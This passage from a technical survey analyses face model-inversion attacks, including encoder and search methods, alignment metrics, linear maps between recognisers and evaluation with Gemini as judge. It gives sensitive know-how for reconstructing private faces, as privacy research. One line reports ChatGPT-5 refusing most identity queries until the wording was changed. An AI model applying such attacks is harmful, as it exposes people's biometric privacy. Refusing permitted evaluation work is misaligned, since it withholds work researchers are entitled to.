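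The extra freedom is most useful when the generator's faces differ from the private ones. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, IF-GMI scored 97.9% with a generator trained on FFHQ photographs, compared with 96.2% for PPA, which searches only latent codes. With a generator trained on faces from museum artworks, IF-GMI scored 94.9% and PPA scored 62.8%. Changing the artwork generator's internal features can produce faces that no latent code would produce on its own.

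Encoders don't seem to benefit from internal StyleGAN grids the way white-box searches do. Adding the branch that predicts such a grid lowered Prediction-to-Image's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.45. A white-box search gets feedback from the target model on every change to the grid, whereas the encoder has to guess much of the grid from a single vector.

### How well each effect is isolated

Prediction-to-Image tests its losses and encoder structure on one Face.evoLVe classifier of people from CelebA. The tests of photograph selection and of the generator each use one other classifier. Liu and colleagues give one score per version with no spread across training runs, so a 4-point difference could disappear in a repeat, but a 46-point one almost certainly would not. Jeong and colleagues report variation across eight runs for the standard version of their attack but only one score for UNet-GAN. MIRROR's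 comparison of latent spaces and IF-GMI's ablations each cover 100 people from one classifier.

The table lists attack accuracy unless it says otherwise:

| Design choice | Measured effect | How cleanly the test isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the identity loss (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.49 to 0.03 | Clean |
| Remove any other single loss (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.49 to between 0.42 and 0.47 | Clean, but the smaller differences may be chance |
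| Train on random photographs (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.59 to 0.34 | Clean |
| Leave out generated faces (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.715 to 0.705 | Clean, but too small to interpret |
| Use fully connected layers (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.49 to 0.45 | Mostly clean; may also remove the regulariser |
| Start from random weights (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.49 to 0.44 | Clean |
| Use a conventional GAN (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.715 to 0.125 | Mixed: changes the generator and latent space and adds a layer |
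| Use StyleGAN with one linear layer (Prediction-to-Image) | 0.715 to 0.005 | Not isolated: changes the encoder, losses and input |
| Use UNet-GAN (Targeted Model Inversion) | 34.1% to 22.0%; coverage almost unchanged | Mixed: changes the generator, latent space and surrogate |
| Remove the critic (2023 template encoder) | 86.82% to 0.02% success | Clean |
| Search W without clipping (MIRROR) | 73.3% of people prefer clipping | Clean |
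| Search W+ instead of W, both clipped (MIRROR) | 78.4% of people prefer W | Clean for a search, but doesn't test an encoder |
| Adjust internal features (IF-GMI) | 0.803 to 0.947 | Clean for a white-box search |
| Remove the limit on feature changes (IF-GMI) | 0.947 to 0.945 | Clean, with almost no effect |

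## Measuring the alignment between output space and latent space

Attack accuracy, the main measure in these ablations, shows whether a whole attack works but not whether the encoder put a face in the right place in the latent space. Liu and colleagues credit their success to "alignment" between prediction vectors and W+, but that word can refer to at least four properties. An encoder can have some of them without the others, so each needs its own test.

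### Four meanings of alignment

For face $i$, let $w_i$ be the true latent code, $p_i$ the target model's output and $\hat{w}_i = E(p_i)$ the code the encoder predicts.

Code accuracy means that the predicted code lies near the true one. A useful score compares the encoder's squared error with the error from always answering with the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{w}_i - w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i - \bar{w} \rVert^2}$$

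A perfect encoder scores 1, an encoder that always returns the average code scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The test works best on generated faces, because a real photograph may have no exact code.

Matching change means that when the output changes a little, the face changes in the right way. For two similar faces $i$ and $j$, the test compares the direction of the predicted change with that of the true change:

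$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle \hat{w}_j - \hat{w}_i,\; w_j - w_i \rangle}{\lVert \hat{w}_j - \hat{w}_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j - w_i \rVert}$$

The result is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.

Neighbour agreement means that faces with similar outputs also have similar codes. For each face, the tester lists the $k$ nearest faces by output, $N_k^p(i)$, and by latent code, $N_k^w(i)$, and averages the overlap:

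$$S_k = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| N_k^p(i) \cap N_k^w(i) \big|$$

A predicted code is plausible if it falls where the generator's input codes normally lie. A simple test compares the mean and spread of each entry, over many predicted codes, with those of the generator's own codes. Measuring the spread helps detect predicted codes that cluster at the centre of W, since each would look normal on its own. The critic in the template encoder of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel learns a more detailed comparison.

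The accuracy of predicted latent codes can conflict with their plausibility. An encoder that minimizes squared error returns the average of all codes that fit an output, and the total variance of those averages is $R^2$ times that of the true codes. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the predicted codes are 0.8 times as spread out as the true ones, and the faces generated from them look too ordinary.

### What Prediction-to-Image measured

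Liu and colleagues started with one private photograph of a target person and several public photographs that the target model had classified as that person. They raised the target's probability in the public photographs' prediction vectors step by step, keeping each vector's total at 1, and generated a face at each step. The faces gradually came to resemble the private photograph, and their latent codes moved closer to that photograph's code. Classifiers for identity and for five attributes (bangs, blond hair, a slightly open mouth, no beard and smiling) showed the same trend.

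This tests matching change in only one direction. A vector of 1,000 probabilities can change in 999 independent directions, and the test raises one score for one target. It also has no control, such as raising another person's score by the same amount. Smiling and an open mouth vary between photographs of the same person, so a higher score for that person should not generally produce them. These features may have appeared because most of the target's training photographs show a smile. The trend also has limits, since larger increases sharply reduced attack accuracy.

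A second test used InterFaceGAN, an editing method that looks for a flat boundary in latent space between faces with and without an attribute. Moving a code at right angles to the boundary adds or removes the attribute. Liu and colleagues edited the averaged code $w_{ens}$ of a target person by

$$w_{edit} = w_{ens} + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the direction for golden hair or bushy eyebrows and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The directions came from work on ordinary images, yet they also worked on this code, and some edits made the target model more confident in the right person.

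Liu and colleagues take this as proof that their encoder aligns predictions with W+. The result is good evidence that the code is plausible, since the usual editing directions still work on it, but weak evidence that the code is accurate, because the same edit would probably turn the average face blond too.

They also trained classifiers for 40 facial attributes and applied them to the successful reconstructions. Prediction-to-Image scored 72.6% overall, compared with 70.2% for RLB-MI and 71.2% for BREP-MI. For baldness, every attack scored between 98.0% and 98.6%, probably because few of the people are bald, so a face with hair is nearly always correct. The scores for high cheekbones are more informative, with 89.9% for Prediction-to-Image and no more than 72.5% for any other attack. The test pools the attributes from all of a person's photographs, so it can't show whether the encoder recovered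 the details behind a particular vector.

### The quality of the first code

Jeong and colleagues found that, even before refinement, the encoder in Targeted Model Inversion gave faces that were closer to the originals and had better coverage than those from random or highest-confidence codes. The highest-confidence codes had high attack accuracy but did worse than the encoder's codes on every other measure.

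That result distinguishes recognising the person from recovering the photograph. The comparison tests the accuracy of the latent codes indirectly, through images. Jeong and colleagues know the true code of every generated face, so they could also compute $R^2$ on faces kept out of training. This would show how much of the final error comes from the encoder and how much from the surrogate.

Other attacks also depend on the starting code. According to the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a well-chosen set of starting codes tends to give better reconstructions. The survey describes C2FMI, an attack that trains an inverse network to turn confidence scores back into another network's image features. C2FMI uses the inverse network to find codes that produce faces close to the target, then starts its main search from those codes.

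### General tools for comparing two spaces

Several standard measures compare two sets of vectors for the same faces. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one row per face and each column's mean subtracted. For example, $X$ could contain log-probabilities and $Y$ latent codes.

Linear regression finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts one space from the other:

$$A^* = \arg\min_A \lVert XA - Y \rVert_F^2$$

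Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The tester fits $A$ on some faces and computes $R^2$ on others. A high $R^2$ means a very simple encoder would be enough.

Procrustes alignment solves the same problem but allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances between faces. If $X$ and $Y$ have different numbers of columns, the tester first adds columns of zeros to the smaller one. The best matrix is then $UV^\top$, where $X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. If this map does as well as regression, the faces have nearly the same arrangement in both spaces, up to a rotation or reflection.

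Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a similarity score without fitting a map. Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

CKA is a normalised form of HSIC, the dependence measure that Torp and colleagues used in their experiments. CKA is 1 when the two spaces differ only by rotation, reflection or uniform scaling, and 0 when no column of one is correlated with any column of the other.

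The shared nearest neighbours score $S_k$ above uses only the order of distances. It can therefore detect a curved relation that regression misses, but its value depends on $k$ and on which faces are in the sample.

What all these tools measure depends on which vectors they compare. Comparing the outputs $p_i$ with the encoder's own codes $\hat{w}_i$ tests very little, because the codes are computed from the outputs and even an untrained encoder can keep similar vectors close together. Comparing the outputs with the true codes shows whether the two spaces are aligned at all, and comparing the predicted codes with the true codes shows how well the encoder maps one space to the other.

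Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues report any of these general measures. The closest example in the template literature is the linear adapter for Arc2Face, a regression between two template spaces, but its developers judged it by whether a recogniser accepted the resulting faces.

### Three encoders with misleading scores

A small example shows where the measures go wrong. Suppose two people are each photographed once smiling and once serious. The first number in a latent code sets the person and the second sets the expression, so the true codes are (3, 1) and (3, −1) for one person and (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) for the other. The evaluation classifier's features are the same two numbers.

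The first encoder always returns the average face, (0, 0). The second gets the person right but the expression wrong, so it returns (3, −1) for (3, 1), for example. The third gets both numbers right but adds an extra number that should be 0. This number is 4 for the first person smiling and the second person serious, and −4 for the other two photographs. It doesn't affect the generator's output, so all four faces come out exactly right.

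| Predicted codes compared with true codes | Average face | Wrong expression | Harmless code error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 50% (chance) | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $R^2$ | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Direction of change, smiling to serious | No change | −1 | 0.24 |
| Shared nearest neighbours ($k = 1$) | All tied | 100% | 0% |
| CKA | Undefined | 1 | 0.49 |

The average-face encoder passes any check of individual codes, because its code is maximally plausible. It would also pass an editing test and score well on rare attributes such as baldness. Its failure is immediately clear from $R^2$ and the spread of the codes.

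The wrong-expression encoder is harder to detect. Reversing one axis leaves every distance unchanged, so neighbour agreement, CKA and a Procrustes fit that allows reflections are all perfect. Coverage is also perfect, because a reconstruction made from one photograph can cover another. The coverage scores of Targeted Model Inversion therefore show that its reconstructions are varied. Its feature distances and its results for glasses are better evidence that the details belong to the right photograph.

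Even $R^2$ is fairly high for this encoder, at 0.6, because most of the distance between codes comes from identity. Subtracting each person's average code first leaves only the expression, and $R^2$ drops to −3.

For the encoder with the harmless error, $R^2$ gives a false alarm and ranks a perfect set of faces below the average face. The remedy is to weight each error by its effect on the picture. If the matrix $J_G$ lists how each pixel value changes with each entry of the code, then for small errors

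$$\lVert G(\hat{w}) - G(w) \rVert^2 \approx \lVert J_G(w)\,(\hat{w} - w) \rVert^2$$

In the example, this is zero for the third encoder, as it should be. A tester who cares about identity can replace the pixels with a face recogniser's features.

### Linear maps between generators

Harmless code errors also occur in real generators. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (Asperti and Tonelli, 2022) fitted linear maps between the latent spaces of several face generators, including GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train an encoder and a decoder together. The simple VAE had codes of 64 numbers, and SVAE, a better version, had codes of 150.

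| From | To | Mean squared error in the code | Mean squared error in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Same VAE, trained again | 0.03 | 0.0103 |
| VAE | SVAE | 0.72 | 0.0105 |
| StyleGAN's W | SVAE | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| SVAE | StyleGAN's W | 0.029 | 0.076 |

In the first two rows, the image error is the difference from the original photograph. It is almost the same in both, although SVAE's code error is 24 times as large. A likely reason is that the 20 most important numbers in SVAE's code carry about 75% of the information, so errors in many of the other 130 barely affect the image. For scale, two random CelebA photographs differ by 0.116.

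Unlike the other rows, the last two measure image error against the target generator's own version of the face. Of these two, the row with the smaller code error has the larger image error. Code error is in different units in different latent spaces, so the raw code errors of an encoder into W and an encoder into another space can't be compared.

Asperti and Tonelli conclude that a simple linear map between the latent spaces of different generators keeps most of the information. An attacker with an encoder for one generator might therefore switch to another generator by adding a linear map instead of training a new encoder. But their evidence is pixel error and general appearance, such as pose, colours and background. They did not test whether a face recogniser would still identify the person.

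The new generator also has to be able to generate the face. When Asperti and Tonelli encoded a deliberately varied set of CelebA photographs into W and reconstructed them, the mean squared error was 0.251, compared with 0.026 for faces StyleGAN had generated. A direct search for better codes failed on the same photographs. Their StyleGAN had trained on a selection of 30,000 high-quality portraits and apparently could not produce these faces. If so, no encoder into W could have good code accuracy on them.

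### Linear maps between face recognisers

An encoder trained on ArcFace templates does no better than chance on templates from other recognisers. Either the other recognisers store different information about a face, or they store similar information in different coordinates. Linear maps can help distinguish these explanations.

*Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020) tested such maps between four face recognisers, and *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) fitted both unrestricted linear maps and pure rotations to 11,856 pairs of templates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) reports the most extensive results. It compared four face recognisers and ten general-purpose vision models, fitting each map on 70% of the people in a dataset and testing it on the rest.

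Their main test takes a vector from one model, maps it into another model's space and looks for the nearest face there. These are the shares of searches on LFW that found the right person:

| From | To | No map | Procrustes | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | AdaFace | 0.20% | 99.62% | 99.62% |
| AdaFace | KPRPE | 0.25% | 98.84% | 98.85% |
| KPRPE | MagFace | 0.23% | 98.76% | 98.80% |
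| Florence-2 | Kosmos-2 | 0.21% | 58.19% | 94.16% |
| SAM | InternVL3 | 0.68% | 6.66% | 46.18% |

For the face recognisers in the first three rows, a rotation works as well as an unrestricted linear map, so their spaces contain nearly the same arrangement of people in different coordinates. The general-purpose models in the last two rows need stretching as well as rotation. SAM, a model trained to outline objects, fits poorly even with both. More flexible, nonlinear maps improved the fit little.

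The rotations also worked on new photographs. Rubab and colleagues fitted maps on CFP, a set of controlled frontal portraits, and tested them on the varied news photographs in LFW. From KPRPE to MagFace, the rotation identified the right person 95.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for linear regression. Regression probably did worse because it has more freedom to fit peculiarities of the training photographs.

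These results suggest that an encoder fails on a new recogniser mainly because the coordinates have changed. An attacker might repair it without retraining. If $A$ is the fitted map from the new recogniser's templates to the old one's and $M$ is the existing encoder, the repaired encoder is

$$\hat{w} = M(n, At)$$

where $t$ is the stolen template and $n$ is the encoder's random input. Rubab and colleagues did not reconstruct any faces, so this remains a prediction. The success of the linear adapter for Arc2Face makes it more likely.

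To fit $A$, the attacker has to run the same photographs through both recognisers. The repair therefore doesn't help with templates of unknown origin, which GMoE-FTI is meant to handle. Rubab and colleagues also rescaled every template to length 1. This removes the differences in length that set MagFace and AdaFace apart in GMoE-FTI's grouping, so the results can't show whether length matters to an encoder.

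Finding the right person is also easier than reproducing a template closely. On the CFP portraits, searching with the rotated ArcFace templates found the right AdaFace match 98.5% of the time, but only 68.4% of genuine pairs passed at a threshold that let through 1% of impostors. The encoder would receive the same imperfect templates, and their errors might affect its reconstructions more than they affected the search.

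This reasoning may extend to classifiers that return probabilities. Since log-probabilities are linear in the features apart from a constant, a linear map between two classifiers' features should also connect their outputs, provided each classifier covers enough people. An encoder trained for one list of 1,000 people could then work for another list.

### Gradients and the generator's manifold

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" for a different quantity, the angle between a classifier's loss gradient and the generator's manifold. The manifold is the thin, curved surface that the generator's possible outputs form within the space of all images. From any face $x = G(z)$ on it, small changes to the code $z$ can move the image in only $k$ independent directions, one for each entry of the code. These directions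 span the tangent space.

A white-box search computes how the loss changes with the pixels, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, and passes this back through the generator:

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J_G^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

This step removes any part of the gradient perpendicular to the tangent space. Peng and colleagues found that the pixel gradients look like noise, and they attribute the success of searches with a generator to this filtering. A search that changes pixels directly would follow the noise.

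Their alignment score is the share of the gradient's length that survives projection onto the tangent space:

$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{\lVert P \, \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert}$$

They take the singular value decomposition of $J_G$, keep the first $k$ left singular vectors, $U_k$, and compute the projection $P = U_k U_k^\top$. Suppose an image had two pixels and the generator could change only the first. A gradient of (3, 4) would project to (3, 0), and the score would be 3/5 = 0.6.

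A random direction in an image of $d$ values scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the length of the latent code. For a 512-number code and a 224 × 224 colour image, this is 0.058. Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random. During a search, the score stayed flat while the classifier's confidence in the target person rose, so the score doesn't measure the progress of an attack.

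#### Training classifiers for higher alignment

Peng and colleagues suspected that a classifier is more vulnerable when its gradients align better with the manifold. To test this, they fine-tuned face classifiers with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} - \beta \, \frac{\lVert P \sum_i \nabla_x f_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_i \nabla_x f_i \rVert}$$

The first part is the usual classification loss, $f_i$ is the logit for person $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward for alignment. They estimated the tangent spaces with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion.

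Adding up the gradients before projecting them saves much computation. Peng and colleagues justify this with an incorrect proof that, for gradients of equal length, the score of the sum never exceeds the average of the separate scores. In the two-pixel example, the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) each score 0.6, but their sum, (1.2, 0), scores 1. Training could therefore raise the score of the sum without aligning the separate gradients. The error does not invalidate the experiment, because Peng and colleagues also measured the gradients during an attack on one of the fine-tuned classifiers and found that their scores had risen.

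The main test used a FaceNet classifier that identifies 100 people from CelebA in 64 × 64 pixel images. A random direction would score about 0.144 in this test.

| Classifier | Alignment score in training | Classification accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

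Models A and B leak slightly more than the ordinary classifier even though they classify less accurately, which would normally make an attack harder. Model C leaks less. Peng and colleagues suggest that too much alignment harms the classifier's ability to generalise and leaves less to recover. Leakage also rose and then fell with another design, IR152. The evidence for their hypothesis is modest because the largest gain is under 3 points and they ran one attack per model.

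They also tried to improve alignment during the attack by averaging the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the generated face. With random crops, flips and small rotations, the accuracy of PPA, a white-box search, rose from 81.5% to 93.8% against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, and the attack took 1.6 times as long. Against a ResNet-152 protected by the BiDO defence, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 62.6%. The alignment scores rose too, but alignment may not explain the whole gain, because averaging over crops and flips also makes it harder for the search to find images that score well only with one exact arrangement of pixels. Adding random noise to the copies instead raised accuracy against the ResNet-18 by only 2.3 points.

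#### Why the score doesn't measure an encoder

A search follows the gradient. If two gradients have the same length, the one with the higher alignment score gives a steeper slope along the faces the generator can produce, so the score is plausibly linked to vulnerability to search.

An encoder receives no gradients from the target model and relies on different faces producing different outputs. Suppose generated faces vary only in width and nose length, and both of a classifier's logits respond only to width. If the logits' gradients lie entirely in the tangent space, the alignment score is a perfect 1, but no encoder can recover nose length from the output.

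Suppose another classifier has one logit for width and one for nose length, and the part of each gradient outside the tangent space is ten times as large as the part inside it. The scores are then $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$. Generated faces never vary in the outside directions, so an encoder can still recover both features from the two logits. Real photographs don't lie exactly on the manifold, so the outside part would disturb their outputs. Low alignment could therefore indirectly make the encoder less accurate on photographs.

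The more relevant quantity for an encoder is how the whole output changes with the latent code. If $J_f$ lists how each output changes with each pixel, a small change $\delta$ in the code changes the output by about

$$J_f J_G \, \delta$$

If a small change in the latent code alters the face but not the classifier's output, no encoder can separate the two faces using their outputs. If the output changes only slightly, rounding or noise can hide the difference. A tester could estimate this sensitivity without the target model's gradients by changing one entry of the code at a time and querying the model with each new face.

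## Testing whether a reconstruction shows the right person

A latent code is useful only if the face generated from it looks like the target person. Attack accuracy measures this with an evaluation classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model and for the same task, choosing one name from a fixed list. Networks with that much in common tend to make the same mistakes, so an image that fools the target model may also fool the evaluation classifier. The attack is then counted as a success even though the face doesn't resemble the intended person.

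### Faces that fool both networks

Ho and colleagues call such a face a false positive. Their definition uses an imaginary perfect judge, $f_{oracle}$, who always recognises the person. If $x_y$ is a real photograph of person $y$ and $x_y^r$ is a reconstruction, the reconstruction is a false positive under the target model $T$ when

$$T(x_y^r) = T(x_y) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{oracle}(x_y^r) \neq f_{oracle}(x_y)$$

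A Type I adversarial example has the same definition in different symbols. It looks clearly different from the original, but the classifier gives it the same label. (The more familiar Type II example looks the same but gets a different label. Both are unrelated to the Type I and Type II tests for templates.) Ho and colleagues conclude that the two are mathematically equivalent. This is true, but only because the definition covers every wrong face that the target model accepts, including an ordinary near miss such as a stranger with the same jaw and eyes. The definition can't explain why the model accepts the face.

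For that they ran an experiment. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on others with similar training, so false positives of this kind should pass the evaluation classifier unusually often. Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the target person. As a control, they took the same number of real photographs of other people and gave each one a random name from the private set. Then they counted how often an evaluation classifier chose the assigned name:

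| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Random strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The evaluation classifiers clearly accept many faces that they should reject. It is less certain that adversarial patterns are the cause, because the control faces are too easy to reject. A stranger assigned a random name has no reason to resemble the person with that name, whereas the attack is designed to produce a face that resembles the target, at least as measured by the target model. A fairer control would use real strangers whom the target model mistakes for the target, like the look-alikes that Prediction-to-Image selects. If the evaluation classifier also accepted about 89% of those, ordinary resemblance would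 be enough to explain the result.

### A language model as the judge

Ho and colleagues replace the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images. In each query, they give Gemini the reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and ask whether they show the same person. They instruct it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Gemini was not trained to classify faces by the identities in the private set, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the target model.

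Ho and colleagues first tried the question on real photographs from FaceScrub. Gemini answered yes for 93.84% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41% of pairs that didn't. On CelebA the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries, but it did about as well as Gemini once they removed the wording about identity.

They then reassessed 27 setups, 23 with undefended classifiers and four with defended ones. All the attacks were white-box searches. Some examples:

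| Attack | Target model and private data | Generator's training images | Accuracy, usual classifier | Accuracy, Gemini | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | Museum artworks | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
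| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% | 88.49% |
| KED-MI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% | 41.33% |

No attack reached 80% when Gemini judged the reconstructions. The artwork row gives reason to doubt IF-GMI's success with that generator, although Gemini may also have rejected some good likenesses because they looked like paintings.

The last column is easy to misread. The false-positive rate is the share of faces rejected by Gemini that the usual classifier accepts:

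$$\text{FP rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Here $FP$ is the number of faces that only the classifier accepts, and $TN$ is the number that both reject. In the first row, Gemini rejects 716 of 1,000 PPA reconstructions, and the classifier accepts 645 of these, a false-positive rate of about 90%. The classifier accepts 914 of the 1,000, so about 71% of its successes are false. For PLG-MI with CelebA images, the false-positive rate is higher, at 99.49%, but Gemini rejects only 263 of 1,000 faces, so about 26% of the successes are false.

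The classifier also accepts faces at nearly the same rate whether Gemini approves or rejects them, so its result is almost no help in predicting Gemini's. For PPA, the classifier accepts 94.6% of the faces that Gemini approves and 90.1% of those that Gemini rejects.

The choice of evaluator changes which defence looks best. With a ResNet-101 as the target, TL-DMI cut PPA's accuracy from 84.7% to 34.2% as measured by the usual classifier, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% as measured by Gemini. RoLSS, which removes some of the shortcut connections between a network's layers, looked weaker than TL-DMI when measured by the usual classifier (43.5%) but stronger when measured by Gemini (19.5%). Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI makes the target model's features less like the evaluation classifier's, so fewer false positives carry over from one to the other.

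### How far to trust Gemini's answers

To compare Gemini with people, Ho and colleagues sampled 300 reconstructions from ten setups, showed each to four annotators, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces that people accepted, but it also accepted 22.88% of those that people rejected, which is about five times its error rate on real FaceScrub photographs. Dropping the 85 disputed faces probably made Gemini's agreement with people look better than it is.

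Errors of that size matter when most of the faces are wrong. If Gemini accepts a share $s$ of the right faces and $f$ of the wrong ones, and says yes to a share $r$ of all faces, the true success rate is

$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Gemini accepted 28.37% of PPA's reconstructions. Correcting that figure with Gemini's error rates on real photographs gives a true rate of about 27%, while using its error rates on reconstructions gives about 8%. The error rates on reconstructions can't hold for every attack, because Gemini accepted only 1.56% of IF-GMI's artwork faces, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly accepted 22.88% of the failures there. The drop from 91% is real, but its size is uncertain.

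In a separate comparison with human judgement, Ho and colleagues report false-positive rates of 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the usual classifier, but give no details of the sample. Gemini still clearly does better, but the classifier's rate is lower here than nearly all the rates in the reassessment, which used Gemini's answers as the reference.

The method depends heavily on one family of models. Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08% and Gemini 2.0 gave 28.37%, so the result is stable within the family, but another company's model might give a different result. Rewording the question changed the result more (a standard deviation of 3.21 points) than changing the reference photographs did (0.38 points). Gemini may also recognize the people in these datasets from its own training, because they are celebrities.

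A yes-or-no judgment of identity misses other kinds of leak. The prompt tells Gemini to ignore hairstyle and glasses, which are among the details that an instance-specific attack tries to recover. A reconstructed face that fools a recogniser may also unlock a door, even if no human would mistake it for the right person.

Smith and colleagues' robust evaluator checks reconstructions without a language model. Like Gemini, it gave lower scores than the usual evaluator to faces reconstructed from an ordinary network, but it gave higher scores to faces from adversarially trained ones. The usual test may therefore overstate or understate an attack's success, depending on the target model.

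### Do encoders produce fewer false positives?

A search repeatedly changes a face until the target model classifies it as the target person, which is also how one makes a Type I adversarial example. An encoder doesn't adjust its face to get that classification, so it may produce fewer adversarial images, and its attack accuracy may better reflect how often its faces show the right person.

This is only a hypothesis. Ho and colleagues did not reassess an encoder, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues used an independent judge to check whether their reconstructed faces showed the right person. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

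Early trained inverters seem to have produced faces that people recognised more easily than classifiers did. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* that the 2019 decoder of Yang and colleagues scored under 2% attack accuracy in one test, although people could recognise its faces. They attribute the low score to its pixel loss, which barely penalises small errors in the details that a classifier relies on. They support the claim about people with example pictures but did not measure a recognition rate.

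Zhou and colleagues' remedy could bring false positives back. They add a loss that penalises a reconstruction if a classifier gives it the wrong label, and they mix adversarial examples into the training images. These changes raise attack accuracy, but a decoder trained this way can also learn patterns that lead the classifier to give the right label without making the reconstruction look more like the person.

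Template inverters provide evidence against the hypothesis. Shen and colleagues show faces from two earlier inverters that pass a recogniser's check even though the eyes, nose or mouth visibly differ from the original. These are selected examples, but they show that an inverter can produce false positives without searching at attack time. Its training already rewards faces that a recogniser accepts.

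The label-only search of Kahla and colleagues shows that avoiding gradients is not enough protection either. When Ho and colleagues had Gemini judge the reconstructions, the search's accuracy fell only from 80.94% to 72.91%, but the usual classifier still accepted 79.01% of the faces that Gemini rejected. Targeted Model Inversion also ends with a search, which it runs on a surrogate model, so the hypothesis applies better to its first latent code than to its final one.

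A direct test would run an encoder and a search against the same classifier and the same people, then ask human judges whether each reconstructed face shows the right person. The comparison should include only faces that the evaluation classifier accepts, to measure how many of those successes are false.

### Training and testing with related recognisers

Encoders have their own circularity problem when face-recognition networks are used in both training and testing. Prediction-to-Image trains with one such network, ArcFace, as its identity loss, and removing that loss eliminates nearly all its attack accuracy. The test score comes from another face-recognition network, which Liu and colleagues took from the work that introduced Face.evoLVe, one of their target models. Its developers trained it on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned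 it on their private data for the test. If both networks respond to the same patterns, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better likeness.

One way to detect this is to test with a recogniser that took no part in training. Shen and colleagues did so for four encoders that invert ArcFace templates and use ArcFace in the training loss. The table gives Type II TAR on LFW at a FAR of 0.1%:

| Encoder | Tested with ArcFace | Tested with ElasticFace |
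|---|---|---|
| 2023 encoder | 69.8% | 35.4% |
| CLIP-FTI | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| LBFTI | 95.1% | 94.1% |

The 2023 encoder's success rate falls by half and CLIP-FTI's by more than a third. The rate for MSE-StyleGAN3, which trains on generated faces and fits their known latent codes, falls very little, perhaps because those codes don't depend on a recogniser's output.

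The pattern doesn't hold in the other direction. With ElasticFace templates and losses, the 2023 encoder scored 41.1% under ElasticFace and 45.8% under ArcFace, and CLIP-FTI also scored higher under the recogniser not used in training. Recognisers differ in how many genuine pairs they accept, so a change in score reflects both that difference and any effect of shared training. The score for LBFTI's faces from ArcFace templates ranged from 95.1% under ArcFace to 59.5% under FaceNet. Reporting each recogniser's result for genuine photographs would help separate the two causes.

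*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts an inversion as successful only if a recogniser other than the one under attack rates the face as similar enough to the target. The final score averages the results from two recognisers, ArcFace and AdaFace. The thresholds are lenient. ArcFace's is a cosine similarity of 0.1051, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, whereas Dai and colleagues needed about 0.28 in their tests to hold the false acceptance rate at 0.1%. For an encoder, the testing recogniser should also differ from the one used in the identity loss.

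### What human judges can add

Liu and colleagues ran a user study with 20 people and 50 target identities. For each identity, participants saw five real photographs and two reconstructions, one from Prediction-to-Image and one from RLB-MI, and chose the better match. They preferred Prediction-to-Image 74.4% of the time.

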